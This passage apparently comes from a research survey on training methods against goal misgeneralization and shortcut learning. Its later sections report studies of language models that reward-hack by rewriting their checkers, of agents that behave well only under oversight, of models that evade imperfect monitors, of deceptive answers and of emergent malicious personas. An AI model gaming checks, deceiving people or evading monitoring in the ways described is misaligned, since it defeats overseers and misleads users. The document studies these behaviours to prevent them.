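If nobody knows the proxy, Ross and colleagues suggest training one network, marking the features with the largest gradients, and training another network that must avoid them. Repeating this produces networks that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert picks the one with the best reasons. Similarly, a person chose between two candidate reward functions for the CoinRun agent ACE.

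However, an input gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes in the input. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that when a network is very confident, its input gradients can be tiny even for a feature that decides the answer. A penalty on those gradients could then be low even though replacing the whole feature would change the prediction.

### Making the representation independent of the proxy

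*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) penalizes the representation instead of the input gradients. Each training example has a main label y and an auxiliary label v for the shortcut, such as the background behind a bird. The penalty is meant to make the representation φ(x) have the same distribution for both values of v.

To measure the difference between two distributions P and Q, they use the maximum mean discrepancy:

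MMD(P, Q) = max over functions ω of (average of ω under P − average of ω under Q)

The maximum is over a large class of smooth functions, and the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. The network consists of φ and a classifier h, trained to minimize

Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²(φ when v = 0, φ when v = 1)

Both terms use the weights

u(y, v) = P(y)P(v) / P(y, v)

which make y and v unrelated in the weighted data. Suppose 90% of waterbirds have a water background, 90% of landbirds have a land background, and both kinds of bird are equally common. Each example with the usual background has a weight of 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56, and each exception has a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5.

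Without these weights, the penalty would conflict with the task. If the background usually matches the bird, a representation that reveals the bird also partly reveals the background, so forcing the representation to be independent of the background would discard information about the bird.

The method comes with a guarantee. If the discrepancy in the unconfounded population is at most τ, then

loss after the shift < loss without confounding + 2τ

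This holds for any change in how often y and v occur together, as long as the overall frequency of y and how labels produce images stay the same. It also requires the representation to determine y exactly and a certain combination of functions to belong to the class used in the MMD.

Makar and colleagues tested the method on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The scores below are AUROCs. Each is the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance.

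| Method | Same mix as in training | Sex unrelated to pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

These figures are averages over five runs, with a standard error of less than 0.01 for the full method and about 0.07 for the ordinary network. On bird images with artificial backgrounds, the full method also did best when the test data differed most from the training data.

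All of this assumes overlap: every combination of y and v must occur in the training data. When training is fully confounded, some combinations are missing, and calculating their weights would require dividing by zero. The penalty alone would do harm, as the two-feature example shows. If s always equals p, the representation is (a₁, a₂) when the wall is to the right and (−a₁, −a₂) when it is to the left. These are identical only if both strengths are zero, which removes the coin from the representation along with the wall.

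For a CoinRun agent, y could be the side the coin is on and v the side the end wall is on. The designer could then apply the penalty to labelled pictures, without using rewards, but some pictures would have to show the coin and the wall on opposite sides. Makar and colleagues also note that the designer must know the shortcut in advance and that their method handles only one binary shortcut at a time, though they suggest extensions.

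### Directing the network towards the relevant part of the input

It may be easier to say where the important information is than to list everything unimportant. Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, use such knowledge for what they call priming. A small network sees only the "key input" k(x), for instance the main object cropped from a photograph, and makes a rough prediction ζ. The main network then receives both the full input and ζ:

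ζ = g(k(x)) and ŷ = f(x, ζ)

Both networks learn to predict the correct answer. The main network does not have to use ζ, but ζ is already nearly correct and very easy to use, so it acts as a better shortcut.

Unlike privileged information, the priming variable remains available after training, because the small network can always compute it from the input. If the variable encodes the coin's direction with strength 4 in the two-feature example, the action head receives coin features of strengths 1 and 4 and a wall feature of strength 3. The coin's share is then (1 + 16)/(1 + 16 + 9) ≈ 65%, enough for the agent to choose the coin over the wall.

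A toy experiment shows that ζ can strongly influence what a network learns. Wen and colleagues trained networks on the function 1.5x⁵ + 2x for x between 0 and 1, where its values are close to those of 1.5x⁴ + 2x. They then tested the networks for x between 1 and 2, where the two functions diverge.

| Extra input ζ | Test error against the x⁵ function | Test error against the x⁴ function |
|---|---|---|
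| 0 | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| x⁴ | 9.1 | 0.26 |
| x⁵ | 0.24 | 9.1 |

All three networks fitted the training data about equally well. The one given x⁴ learned the x⁴ function, although the training labels came from the other function. When a case is ambiguous, priming can therefore lead a network to the wrong answer just as easily as to the right one.

Priming with the cropped animal raised accuracy from 42.6% to 49.0% on photographs of animals in partly unfamiliar settings. A network that saw only the crop reached 47.5%, so much of the benefit came from removing the background. In a driving simulator, the key input was the latest video frame and the proxy was the car's previous action. Ordinary imitators often stopped at a light and never started again. They completed 34.1% of routes and ran out of time on 36.1 of 100 routes. Primed agents completed 49.3% and ran out of time on 12.0. Agents that saw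 only the latest frame completed 13.1%, because they couldn't judge their own speed. The same architecture without a key input completed 37.1%, so most of the improvement depended on the choice of input.

Human gaze can provide similar guidance. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) addresses causal confusion, where an imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. For example, a driving agent may learn to brake when the dashboard brake light is on, because the light is always on when the expert brakes in the recordings. The expert looks at the traffic light instead, and an eye tracker can record this.

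The researchers turned each recording into a mask g over the image, bright where the expert looked shortly before, during or after that frame. The loss is

L = L_imitation + λ · (average squared difference between the activation map and g)

To get the activation map, the method averages the absolute activations of the last convolutional layer over channels, applies a softmax, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Unlike a label head, this loss has no trainable layers of its own, so training can reduce it only by changing the encoder.

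They tested it on 15 Atari games, each in a normal version and a confounded one that displayed the previous action on the screen during training. The table gives the average improvement in score over ordinary imitation.

| Use of gaze in training | Normal games | Confounded games |
|---|---|---|
| Predict gaze coordinates as an extra output | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| Match the activation map to the gaze mask | 13.0% | 27.1% |

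With eight networks per game, this is fairly good evidence that shaping the activations directly works better here than adding an output. But the gaze mask did not remove the confusion, since in 11 of the 15 games, agents trained with it on the confounded version still scored lower than ordinary imitators did on the normal version.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that the proxy doesn't affect where the expert looks. They acknowledge that experts get distracted, and that the method doesn't address the tendency to copy previous actions, which has no location in the image. The method would also struggle with CoinRun's training levels, where a player looking at the coin is also looking at the end wall. Such data can come from clicks as well as eye tracking. *Neglected Free Lunch* (Han, Choe and colleagues, 2023) trains image classifiers to predict where annotators happened to click while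 labelling the images.

### Why a better saliency map may not mean better generalization

Some of these methods encourage networks to respond to the right part of an image, and saliency maps are a natural way to check whether they do. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, set out to show that correcting the map improves generalization, but found that either often happened without the other.

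They trained the same network in six ways, five of which used masks marking the relevant region:

- ordinary training
- training only on masked images, in which they shuffled the pixels outside the region
- ActDiff, which penalizes the distance between the activations for the full and masked versions of an image
- an adversarial version, in which a second network tries to tell those activations apart and the first learns to prevent it
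- GradMask, which penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the region
- the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues

On simple artificial images, where the proxy was a box in one corner, networks with better maps also generalized better. This did not hold for the medical images. In one task, the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken predicted whether the patient had an enlarged heart. In the other, the direction of the X-ray predicted pneumonia. Each relationship held for 90% of the sick patients in training and was reversed at test. "Overlap" in the table is the agreement between the gradient map and the mask, where 1 is perfect.

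| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from far below chance to 0.68, while its map became slightly worse. GradMask produced the best map, but its AUC only reached chance. The input-gradient penalty, which had worked well on coloured squares and grey corners, changed almost nothing. Some methods also hurt performance when there was no shortcut to remove. ActDiff, for example, lowered the pneumonia AUC from 0.76 to 0.60.

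Viviano and colleagues offer several explanations. Filters learned inside the marked region may also respond to similar patterns outside it, so a network trained on masked images can still highlight the shoulders. The region may contain proxies too, which masking the rest of the image doesn't remove. Or the proxy may have no particular location. If one hospital's images had higher contrast, for example, every pixel of the heart would reveal the hospital, so a network could use only the heart and still base its decision on the hospital.

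The datasets were small and the shifts large, so noise may partly explain the missing relationship, as the researchers acknowledge. But their results are stronger evidence against judging a network by its map than against the training methods, several of which improved generalization. The Pong agents are a similar case, since their maps looked sensible and the problem appeared only when the opponent was hidden.

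### What the designer must know beforehand

The methods differ in whether the designer needs to identify the intended feature, the proxy or both.

| Method | Intended feature | Proxy | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with a chosen list of concepts | Yes, with everything else the task needs | Only well enough to leave it out | Concept labels that the proxy doesn't easily predict |
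| Deleting a concept, as in Pong | No | Yes | An extractor that keeps the two apart |
| Input-gradient penalty | No | Yes, and where it appears | The two occupy different parts of the input |
| Repeatedly training for different reasons | Well enough to recognize it afterwards | No | A person can interpret each network |
| Independence penalty | Yes | Yes | Every combination of the two in the data |
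| Priming | Roughly where it is | Only well enough to exclude it | A key input that is informative alone |
| Gaze | No, if an expert looks at it | No | The expert doesn't look at the proxy |

Some methods need no label for either feature. They look for a predictor that works equally well in several training environments, assuming that a proxy will be less reliable in some than in others. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) shows that two leading versions can fail if the proxy separates the classes perfectly in every environment. In one example, a predictor that uses only the proxy meets all the conditions, makes no errors in training, and gets every answer wrong after the proxy reverses.

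Nearly all the methods in the table also depend on the proxy being something in the input. If an agent has simply learned to move right, as the original CoinRun agent seems to have done, there is no object to delete from its concepts or pixel to mask. Suppose a perfect bottleneck passes on only the coin's direction c, which is 1 for right and −1 for left. The action head computes f = wc + b, where b is a constant, and is trained to output 1 for moving right. In training the coin is always to the right, so c = 1 and gradient descent from zero ends at w = b = ½. When the coin is to the left, f = −½ + ½ = 0, and the agent has no preference. If the bottleneck encodes the coin's direction more weakly, as ±½ instead of ±1, the constant supplies 80% of the output in training, and the agent moves right even when the coin is to the left.

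Independent training may avoid this problem, because f learns from true concept values, without images. A designer who can't produce realistic levels with the coin on the left could still train f in a bare simulation of positions and obstacles, with the coin on either side, and connect it to g afterwards. The agent would then depend on g to locate coins in positions where they may never have appeared in the training images.

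## Acting directly on activations and gradients during training

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and control which parts of the network learn from which episodes. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this by changing how training updates flow back through the network.

Training has two passes. The forward pass computes the output from the input, and the backward pass works out how each parameter should change to reduce the loss. Gradient routing alters only the backward pass. For each training example, the designer supplies a mask m for some of the activations, and the code replaces each of these activations with

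act·m + stopgrad(act)·(1 − m)

The function stopgrad returns its input unchanged, but the backward pass treats the result as a constant. The two terms always add up to act, so the mask never affects the network's output. Training proceeds as usual where m is 1. Where m is 0, the activation passes no gradient back to the layers that produced it, so the example can change those layers only through other paths.

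The mask doesn't stop training from changing the weights that multiply the activation. In the two-feature example, suppose the designer masks the wall's activation, a₂p, in every episode. The encoder can no longer strengthen that activation, but the action head's weight w₂ grows as before, because its gradient depends on the activation's value. With a fixed encoder, the coin's share of the output stays at 10%. Masking the product w₂a₂p instead keeps w₂ at zero and raises the coin's share to 100%.

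Real networks have no unit set aside for the wall, so the designer uses labelled examples to give each behaviour its own part of the network. Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Images of 0–4 updated only the part of the network that produces the first 16 numbers, and images of 5–9 only the part that produces the last 16. A separate decoder given only the last 16 numbers had an average pixel error of about 0.09 on digits 5–9 and 0.32 on digits 0–4. The split also required a penalty on large encodings, because without one, an encoder trained on only some digits still retained enough information to reconstruct the others.

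### A diamond, a ghost and few labels

Cloud and colleagues applied gradient routing to an agent in a 5-by-5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one, or after 32 steps. The designer wants the agent to go to the diamond, but can see which square it reached only in some episodes. Each square is under oversight with probability p, and the agent can see which squares are. The agent can therefore learn a policy of behaving well only when the designer can check.

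The policy contains two expert networks and a gate Γ between 0 and 1:

combined output = Γ · E_diamond + (1 − Γ) · E_ghost

When a labelled episode ended at the diamond, the update changed the diamond expert but not the ghost expert, and an extra loss trained the gate to favour the diamond expert. When one ended at the ghost, the experts' roles were reversed. Unlabelled episodes trained the whole network normally. In labelled episodes, the agent earned the same reward for either square, so the reward did not favour diamonds. For the test, the researchers set Γ to 1, which switched off the ghost expert.

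With only 1% oversight, the resulting policy did better than expected by chance and outperformed both baselines. With 5%, it did about as well as the baselines did with six times as much oversight. One baseline penalized reaching ghosts under oversight and rewarded reaching any other square. Its agents learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek other nearby ghosts. They were rewarded for reaching those other ghosts, so this isn't goal misgeneralization. The other baseline learned only from labelled episodes, with a correct reward. Below 40% oversight, it never learned to go reliably to the diamond, however long it trained.

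A third comparison method used the true outcomes of a random sample of episodes, which the designer wouldn't have. At 10% oversight, it needed three to four times as many training steps to match gradient routing, but it eventually earned about 0.2 more per episode. The routed agent still walked into a ghost if one lay on the shortest path to the diamond, because switching off the ghost expert stopped the agent from seeking ghosts but didn't make it avoid them.

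Both routing and the gate were necessary for stable performance. With the gate fixed at one half, the experts specialized to some extent early in training, but on average this specialization faded. With a trainable gate but no routing, the experts didn't specialize reliably.

The grid contains both objects, so this experiment includes a separating test, and the final policy competently pursues the intended object. Its goal differs from the baseline agents' goal under the behavioural definition. But the designer selects this goal after training by switching off an expert, and the complete network can still pursue either object.

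The method also needs labelled episodes in which the two goals come apart, which ordinary CoinRun levels don't provide.

### Why a few labels may be enough

Gradient routing can affect examples that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and propose that it happens in three steps:

1. The labelled examples create useful features in the chosen part of the network.
2. These features are also active on related examples without labels, where they reduce the error.
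3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

This deliberately uses the crowding-out effect from gradient starvation. In a language model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the activations. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas".

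They also trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When only some of those stories had labels, routing the labelled ones to extra neurons and then deleting the neurons removed more of the ability than training a new model without the labelled stories, but it also worsened performance on other stories. A method with separate experts, only one of which was active on each example, didn't show this benefit. This fits the explanation, because an inactive feature can't reduce the error on an unlabelled example.

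Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, provide more direct evidence. They block updates to chosen parameters instead of blocking gradients through activations, which closes the gap described in the two-feature example. They trained models on English and Spanish stories and reserved a small set of parameters for Spanish. Unlabeled Spanish stories mostly updated those parameters, and less Spanish leaked into the others as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the approach to several removable modules on a shared core. However, these studies remove knowledge or skills, such as the ability to predict Spanish, which is different from changing a model's goal.

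Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to the choice of data, network region and mask weights, and that their gridworld is very simple. They also distinguish a capability, such as finding a path to an object, from a disposition, which determines whether the agent takes that path. An agent that runs to the wall and one that fetches coins both need to jump over gaps, so deleting a wall-seeking module might remove jumping too. Deleting a module that holds only the disposition avoids this problem, but the remaining layers then receive activations unlike those in training, so the agent may behave incoherently.

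### Routing with a monitor that misses some cheating

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that cheat. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value. The model returned both a solution and the program that checked it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could therefore cheat by replacing the checks with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number must be used once, or substituting an easier problem. An automatic monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

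The GRAFT method adds two sets of neurons to the model, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Both are active when the model writes an answer. If the monitor flags the answer, only the forget adapter learns from it, with its gradient doubled. Otherwise both adapters learn. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter. To keep the model working well without it, they also train the model on separate programming tasks that it can't cheat on, with the forget adapter switched off.

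| Training | Answers that cheated |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged answers | about 26% |
| Both adapters, without routing | about 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the cheating the monitor could detect, but the model learned to remove the rule about using each number once. GRAFT gave the model no incentive to avoid the monitor, because flagged answers kept their reward. The final GRAFT model also solved more problems honestly than the original model.

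Absorption may not explain this result. Before the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the model replaced the checks in up to 38% of answers. Replacing them already earned full reward, so other ways of cheating offered little advantage, and the undetected kinds stayed too rare to need absorbing. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory experiments, they didn't find the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues reported.

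Some of what the forget adapter learned did transfer to another task. On LeetCode programming problems, the model cheated in 39.6% of answers with the adapter and 9.9% without it, compared with 11.5% before training. It mostly cheated by writing the expected answers directly into its code, which hadn't been possible in training. But the adapter barely affected the rate of cheating in four of five other versions of the prompts, so the transfer seems to depend on the new task resembling the old one.

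GRAFT can also fail if the model finds a way to cheat on every problem, because it then produces no honest answers to learn from. When cheating was impossible on half the problems, a much simpler method called inoculation prompting worked equally well. It adds an instruction during training that encourages the unwanted behaviour, and removes that instruction afterwards.

These experiments use a wrong reward, so they concern reward hacking instead of goal misgeneralization. They still show that choosing which parameters learn from an example can affect how the final model behaves on examples the monitor can't judge.

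### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a language model behave maliciously in unrelated situations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers from a single field, such as health or car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Its training answers were consistent with both giving bad advice about cars and acting like a malicious character, and it learned to act like a malicious character. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect.

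To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set (here, 2.1 million). They identified the 1,000 features that became most active after training on bad answers and added each one to the original model's activations. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

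The strongest feature responded mainly to speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding any of the ten features to the original GPT-4o made its answers more misaligned, and subtracting them from the retrained models made those models less misaligned. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal actions more often without making it less accurate, whereas adding a satire feature could also cause factual errors.

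The toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the tests didn't detect misalignment until 25% were bad for health advice and 75% for code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering could return misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment.

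A little further training also reversed most of the effect. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four examples per step, on either secure code or correct health advice. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the unrelated data may have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading without fully reversing what the model had learned about code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

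### Does steering during training change what the model learns?

The steering experiments show that persona features influence how a trained model generalizes, but they don't show that supervising those features during training would lead to a different model. Editing the cheese activations of a trained maze agent likewise shows what the agent uses, but not how to train an agent that uses something else. The further training that realigned GPT-4o doesn't show the effect of supervising features either, because it supervised only the model's answers.

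Testing the second claim requires training two models on the same data, intervening on the feature in only one, and comparing them after the intervention ends. Preventative steering allows this comparison because the designer adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. The added direction already makes the unwanted behaviour likely, so the weights need to change less to produce it.

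Preventative steering can't separate two features that always agree, because it reduces how much the agent learns about both without changing their relative importance. In the two-feature example, suppose the designer supplies half of the output through the wall during training. The action head then only has to learn the other half, and its weights still grow in the ratio a₁ : a₂. Once the designer removes the extra input, the coin contributes 0.05 and the wall 0.45, so the agent still runs to the wall.

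Ward and colleagues tested the method on their cheating task, where honest and dishonest answers do differ. They computed the average difference in activations between the two kinds of answer and added it during reinforcement learning. The resulting model cheated less than one trained without an intervention, but it cheated more than the model trained with GRAFT and solved fewer problems. In HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, it replaced the tests with trivial ones in 13.6% of answers, compared with 26.3% without an intervention. But on the LeetCode tasks, it wrote the expected answers into its code 34.7% of the time, slightly more than the 31.2% without an intervention. That difference is too small to mean much with three training runs per method, but there was no sign that the intervention also reduced this kind of cheating.

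Steering during training can also have effects unrelated to the chosen persona. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on a question-answering test rose from 42.5% to 48.9% as the researchers increased the strength of a persona vector from 1 to 5. They suggest that the vector may simply have reduced overfitting, so a random direction of the same size would be a useful control. Refusals of harmful requests also need checking, since *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that earlier work had not directly studied how this kind of steering affects them.

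Narrow training may make such directions unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that in 33 narrowly trained models, the changes in activations on the first few words of unrelated text often revealed the subject of the training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of this effect. A direction for a goal that developed over long and varied training could be much harder to find.

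### Making representations of oneself and others more alike

Self-other overlap fine-tuning trains the representation directly, without first finding a feature. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) uses it to make language models less deceptive. In the paper's main scenario, the model and a burglar named Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Only the model knows which of two rooms contains the object, and Bob asks the model where it is. An answer that sends Bob to the wrong room counts as deceptive.

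The training prompts come in pairs. One asks which room the model would recommend to itself if it wanted to steal an item, and the other asks the same question about Bob. The loss is the average squared difference between the activations on the two prompts at one layer:

L = MSE(A_self, A_other)

The researchers trained each model with five random seeds and tested it on 250 versions of the scenario with new rooms and objects. Their baselines were the original model with and without an instruction to be honest.

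| Model | Original | Told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% deceptive | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models mostly kept their general abilities and could still distinguish their own information from Bob's beliefs. The effect carried over to versions with a different name, objective or wording. In a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving the other character entirely, but Mistral still did so 99.7% of the time.

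These results show that the model's responses changed, but not necessarily that it has a goal of being honest. A model recommending a room to itself would naturally choose the one with the valuable item, so making the two activations alike encourages it to recommend that room to Bob too. A model that always names the room with the expensive object would pass the main test even if it had no goal of being honest. To distinguish this habit from honesty, a test could have Bob ask where the cheap object is, since a model with the habit would still send him to the expensive one. Comparing the method with ordinary training on honest answers would also show how much the loss on activations contributes.

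The reinforcement learning experiment is closer to the question of changing a goal, because training continued to reward deception. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the real goal, while a red agent doesn't and tends to follow it. The researchers first trained a deceptive blue agent, which earned reward when the red agent was near the fake landmark, and an honest one, which simply earned reward for approaching the goal. They then trained the deceptive agent for another 10,000 episodes with the same deceptive reward and an additional loss:

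L = MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v_current, v_baseline)

A_self contains the activations when the red agent is out of view. A_other contains the activations for the same observation, edited to show the red agent nearby. To preserve the agent's abilities, the second term keeps its velocity close to that of the original deceptive agent.

Across eight random seeds, the retrained agent behaved much more like the honest baseline than the deceptive one. The researchers measured this by counting moves towards the fake landmark while the red agent was nearby and the two landmarks lay in clearly different directions. They repeated the count with different thresholds for "nearby" and "clearly different". Overlap in the activations also distinguished the original honest and deceptive agents, with 94% accuracy for samples of 100 to 500 episodes and 100% for larger samples.

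The auxiliary loss therefore changed behaviour even though the reward still favoured deception. However, it may have done so by making the blue agent ignore the red one. If the blue agent's activations are the same whether or not the red agent is in view, its velocity is also the same, and it can't lure the red agent without responding to it. An agent that never receives the red agent's position would be a useful baseline. If it behaved the same way, the change would be better described as a loss of information than as a preference for honesty.

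### Training a model to ignore misleading cues

Activation consistency training, or ACT, also makes two sets of activations more alike, but its pairs differ only in a cue that the model should ignore. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question. They then make a wrapped prompt by adding, for instance, a user's preference for a wrong answer. The loss is

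L = average over t and l of ‖h(wrapped) − stopgrad(h_initial(clean))‖²

where h is the activation at token t and layer l, and h_initial comes from the model before training. The average covers only the text that ends both prompts, because training on every token made the model unstable. Training on the hints written by the model itself, as Li and colleagues do, uses a similar loss to reproduce the effect of helpful text. ACT instead removes the effect of misleading text.

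Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations could help by copying the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying activations at a single layer raised this to only 65%.

They compared ACT with three methods that train on answers. The first, BCT, trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the same answer it gave the clean one. The second, DPO, trains it to prefer that answer to the one it originally gave the wrapped prompt. The third uses answers from an older model. The jailbreak prompts hide a harmful request in text such as a role-play, and the last column shows whether the model still answers harmless requests that look harmful.

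| Training | Resists wrong suggestions, Gemma 3 27B | Resists wrong suggestions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreaks that succeed, Gemini | Harmless requests answered, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 86.0% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Older model's answers | 73.0% | 81.4% | 12.6% | 85.1% |
| DPO | 72.5% | 73.0% | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| BCT | 79.5% | 89.2% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT | 80.1% | 86.7% | 38.1% | 88.3% |

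ACT reduced sycophancy about as well as BCT in Gemma, but made little difference in Gemini. It stopped far fewer jailbreaks than BCT, but caused fewer unnecessary refusals. Combining the two gave almost the same results as BCT alone, perhaps because BCT's gradients dominated. Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT either to be too hard to train or to work much better than BCT, and neither happened.

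Very different changes to the representation can also produce similar behaviour. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT reduced sycophancy while the activations on clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart. ACT kept them close together but barely improved the model's prediction of the clean answers that BCT trains on. So a designer can't assume that better behaviour requires more similar activations.

ACT assumes that the model already behaves well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, ACT could make the model consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues avoided this in the jailbreak experiment by keeping only requests that the model originally refused.

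In the sycophancy result, the change in the model's responses carried over to new questions, since the training and test questions came from different datasets. It is still unclear how the model now treats a user's opinion, because the suggested answer was wrong in both training and testing. A model could do well by ignoring suggestions or by treating them as evidence against an answer. Adding correct suggestions to the test would distinguish these. A model that ignores the user would choose the same answer as on the clean prompt, while one that distrusts the user would move away from answers it had previously got right.

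## Checking that the goal has changed and not only the representation

To show that an auxiliary loss changed an agent's goal, an experiment has to measure what the agent represents, whether it uses that information, and what it then chooses. Lampinen and colleagues measured choices after confounded training, and Mini and colleagues edited activations in an agent that had no auxiliary loss. The CoinRun experiment described here is a proposed design that would combine the two approaches.

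### A proposed CoinRun experiment

The experiment uses the same agent and standard training run as Langosco and colleagues, with 200 million steps on 100,000 levels that all have the coin at the end. The designer adds a linear label head to the last shared layer, which also feeds the action head, and trains it from the first step. The label head predicts the coin's horizontal and vertical distance from the agent, or that no coin is in view.

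The labeled images are still frames from another 2,000 levels, where the coin's position is random. The agent never plays these levels, so it earns no reward on them. In the frames, the coin's position should be unrelated to the end wall's, and the coin should be behind the agent about as often as ahead.

| Condition | Extra training | What a comparison with the coin head tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | None | Whether the coin head has any effect |
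| Coin head | The frames, with true coin positions | |
| Shuffled labels | The frames, each with another frame's coin position | Whether any prediction task would do |
| End head | The frames, with the position of the level's end | Whether the choice of feature matters |
| Unlabelled frames | The frames, which the network learns to redraw | Whether seeing moved coins is enough |
| Moved-coin levels | The agent plays the 2,000 levels for reward | How close the labels come to direct training |

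The last condition makes up about 2% of the training levels. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, that share cut goal failures to roughly a third.

In the shuffled condition, each frame should keep the same wrong label throughout training. If the label changed each time the frame appeared, the head would soon learn to predict the average and then have little effect on the shared layers. The shuffle must also break the link between what a frame shows and its label. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment with shuffled and random targets, and another condition that consistently replaces each label with a different one. Consistent replacement would not work as a control in CoinRun, because the network would still have to find the coin to predict the label, just as it does with the ordinary coin head.

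Another experiment in the same paper groups together runs that differ only in the auxiliary target. Here, the designer would likewise use the same starting weights, level order and λ for every condition with a head, and would choose λ using only ordinary levels.

### Three measurements

After training, the designer deletes the label heads and trains a new linear probe on each agent's last shared layer to predict the coin's position. The first measurement is how well each probe does this on unused levels.

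The second is an activation intervention. The designer takes two frames, A and B, that differ only in which side of the agent the coin is on, and computes

h′ = h_A + P(h_B − h_A)

where P keeps only the directions that the probe uses. The action head then receives frame A with frame B's coin information. Replacing the whole layer would be pointless, because the action head reads nothing else and would simply choose its move for frame B.

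The designer counts how often the agent's preferred move changes towards the coin's new side. One control uses frames with the coin in the same place but different surroundings, and the other uses an equal number of random directions. Mini and colleagues needed the first kind of control because their cheese channels also carried other information.

An edit may change the probe's output and nothing else. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's predictions but not the language model's behaviour. Removing features that the probe shared with the model changed the model's output far more often. The designer therefore has to score the agent's moves rather than the probe's output. But the probe is still necessary, because an intervention can show that activations matter without showing what information they carry, as Huang and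 Chang point out.

The third measurement is the coin rate over competent runs on levels with moved coins. In half of these levels, the agent should start in the middle with the coin behind it, because an agent that only moves right can still collect coins in its path.

| Hypothesis about the coin head | Probe accuracy | Effect of swapping coin information | Coin rate over competent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
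| It changes the goal | High | Moves turn towards the coin's new side | Well above reward alone and the three controls |
| It changes only the representation | High | Little change | Same as reward alone |
| It improves general skill | Higher than reward alone | Little change | Same as reward alone, with fewer deaths |
| It makes the coin a landmark for some other goal | High | Moves change, but not towards the coin | Same as reward alone |
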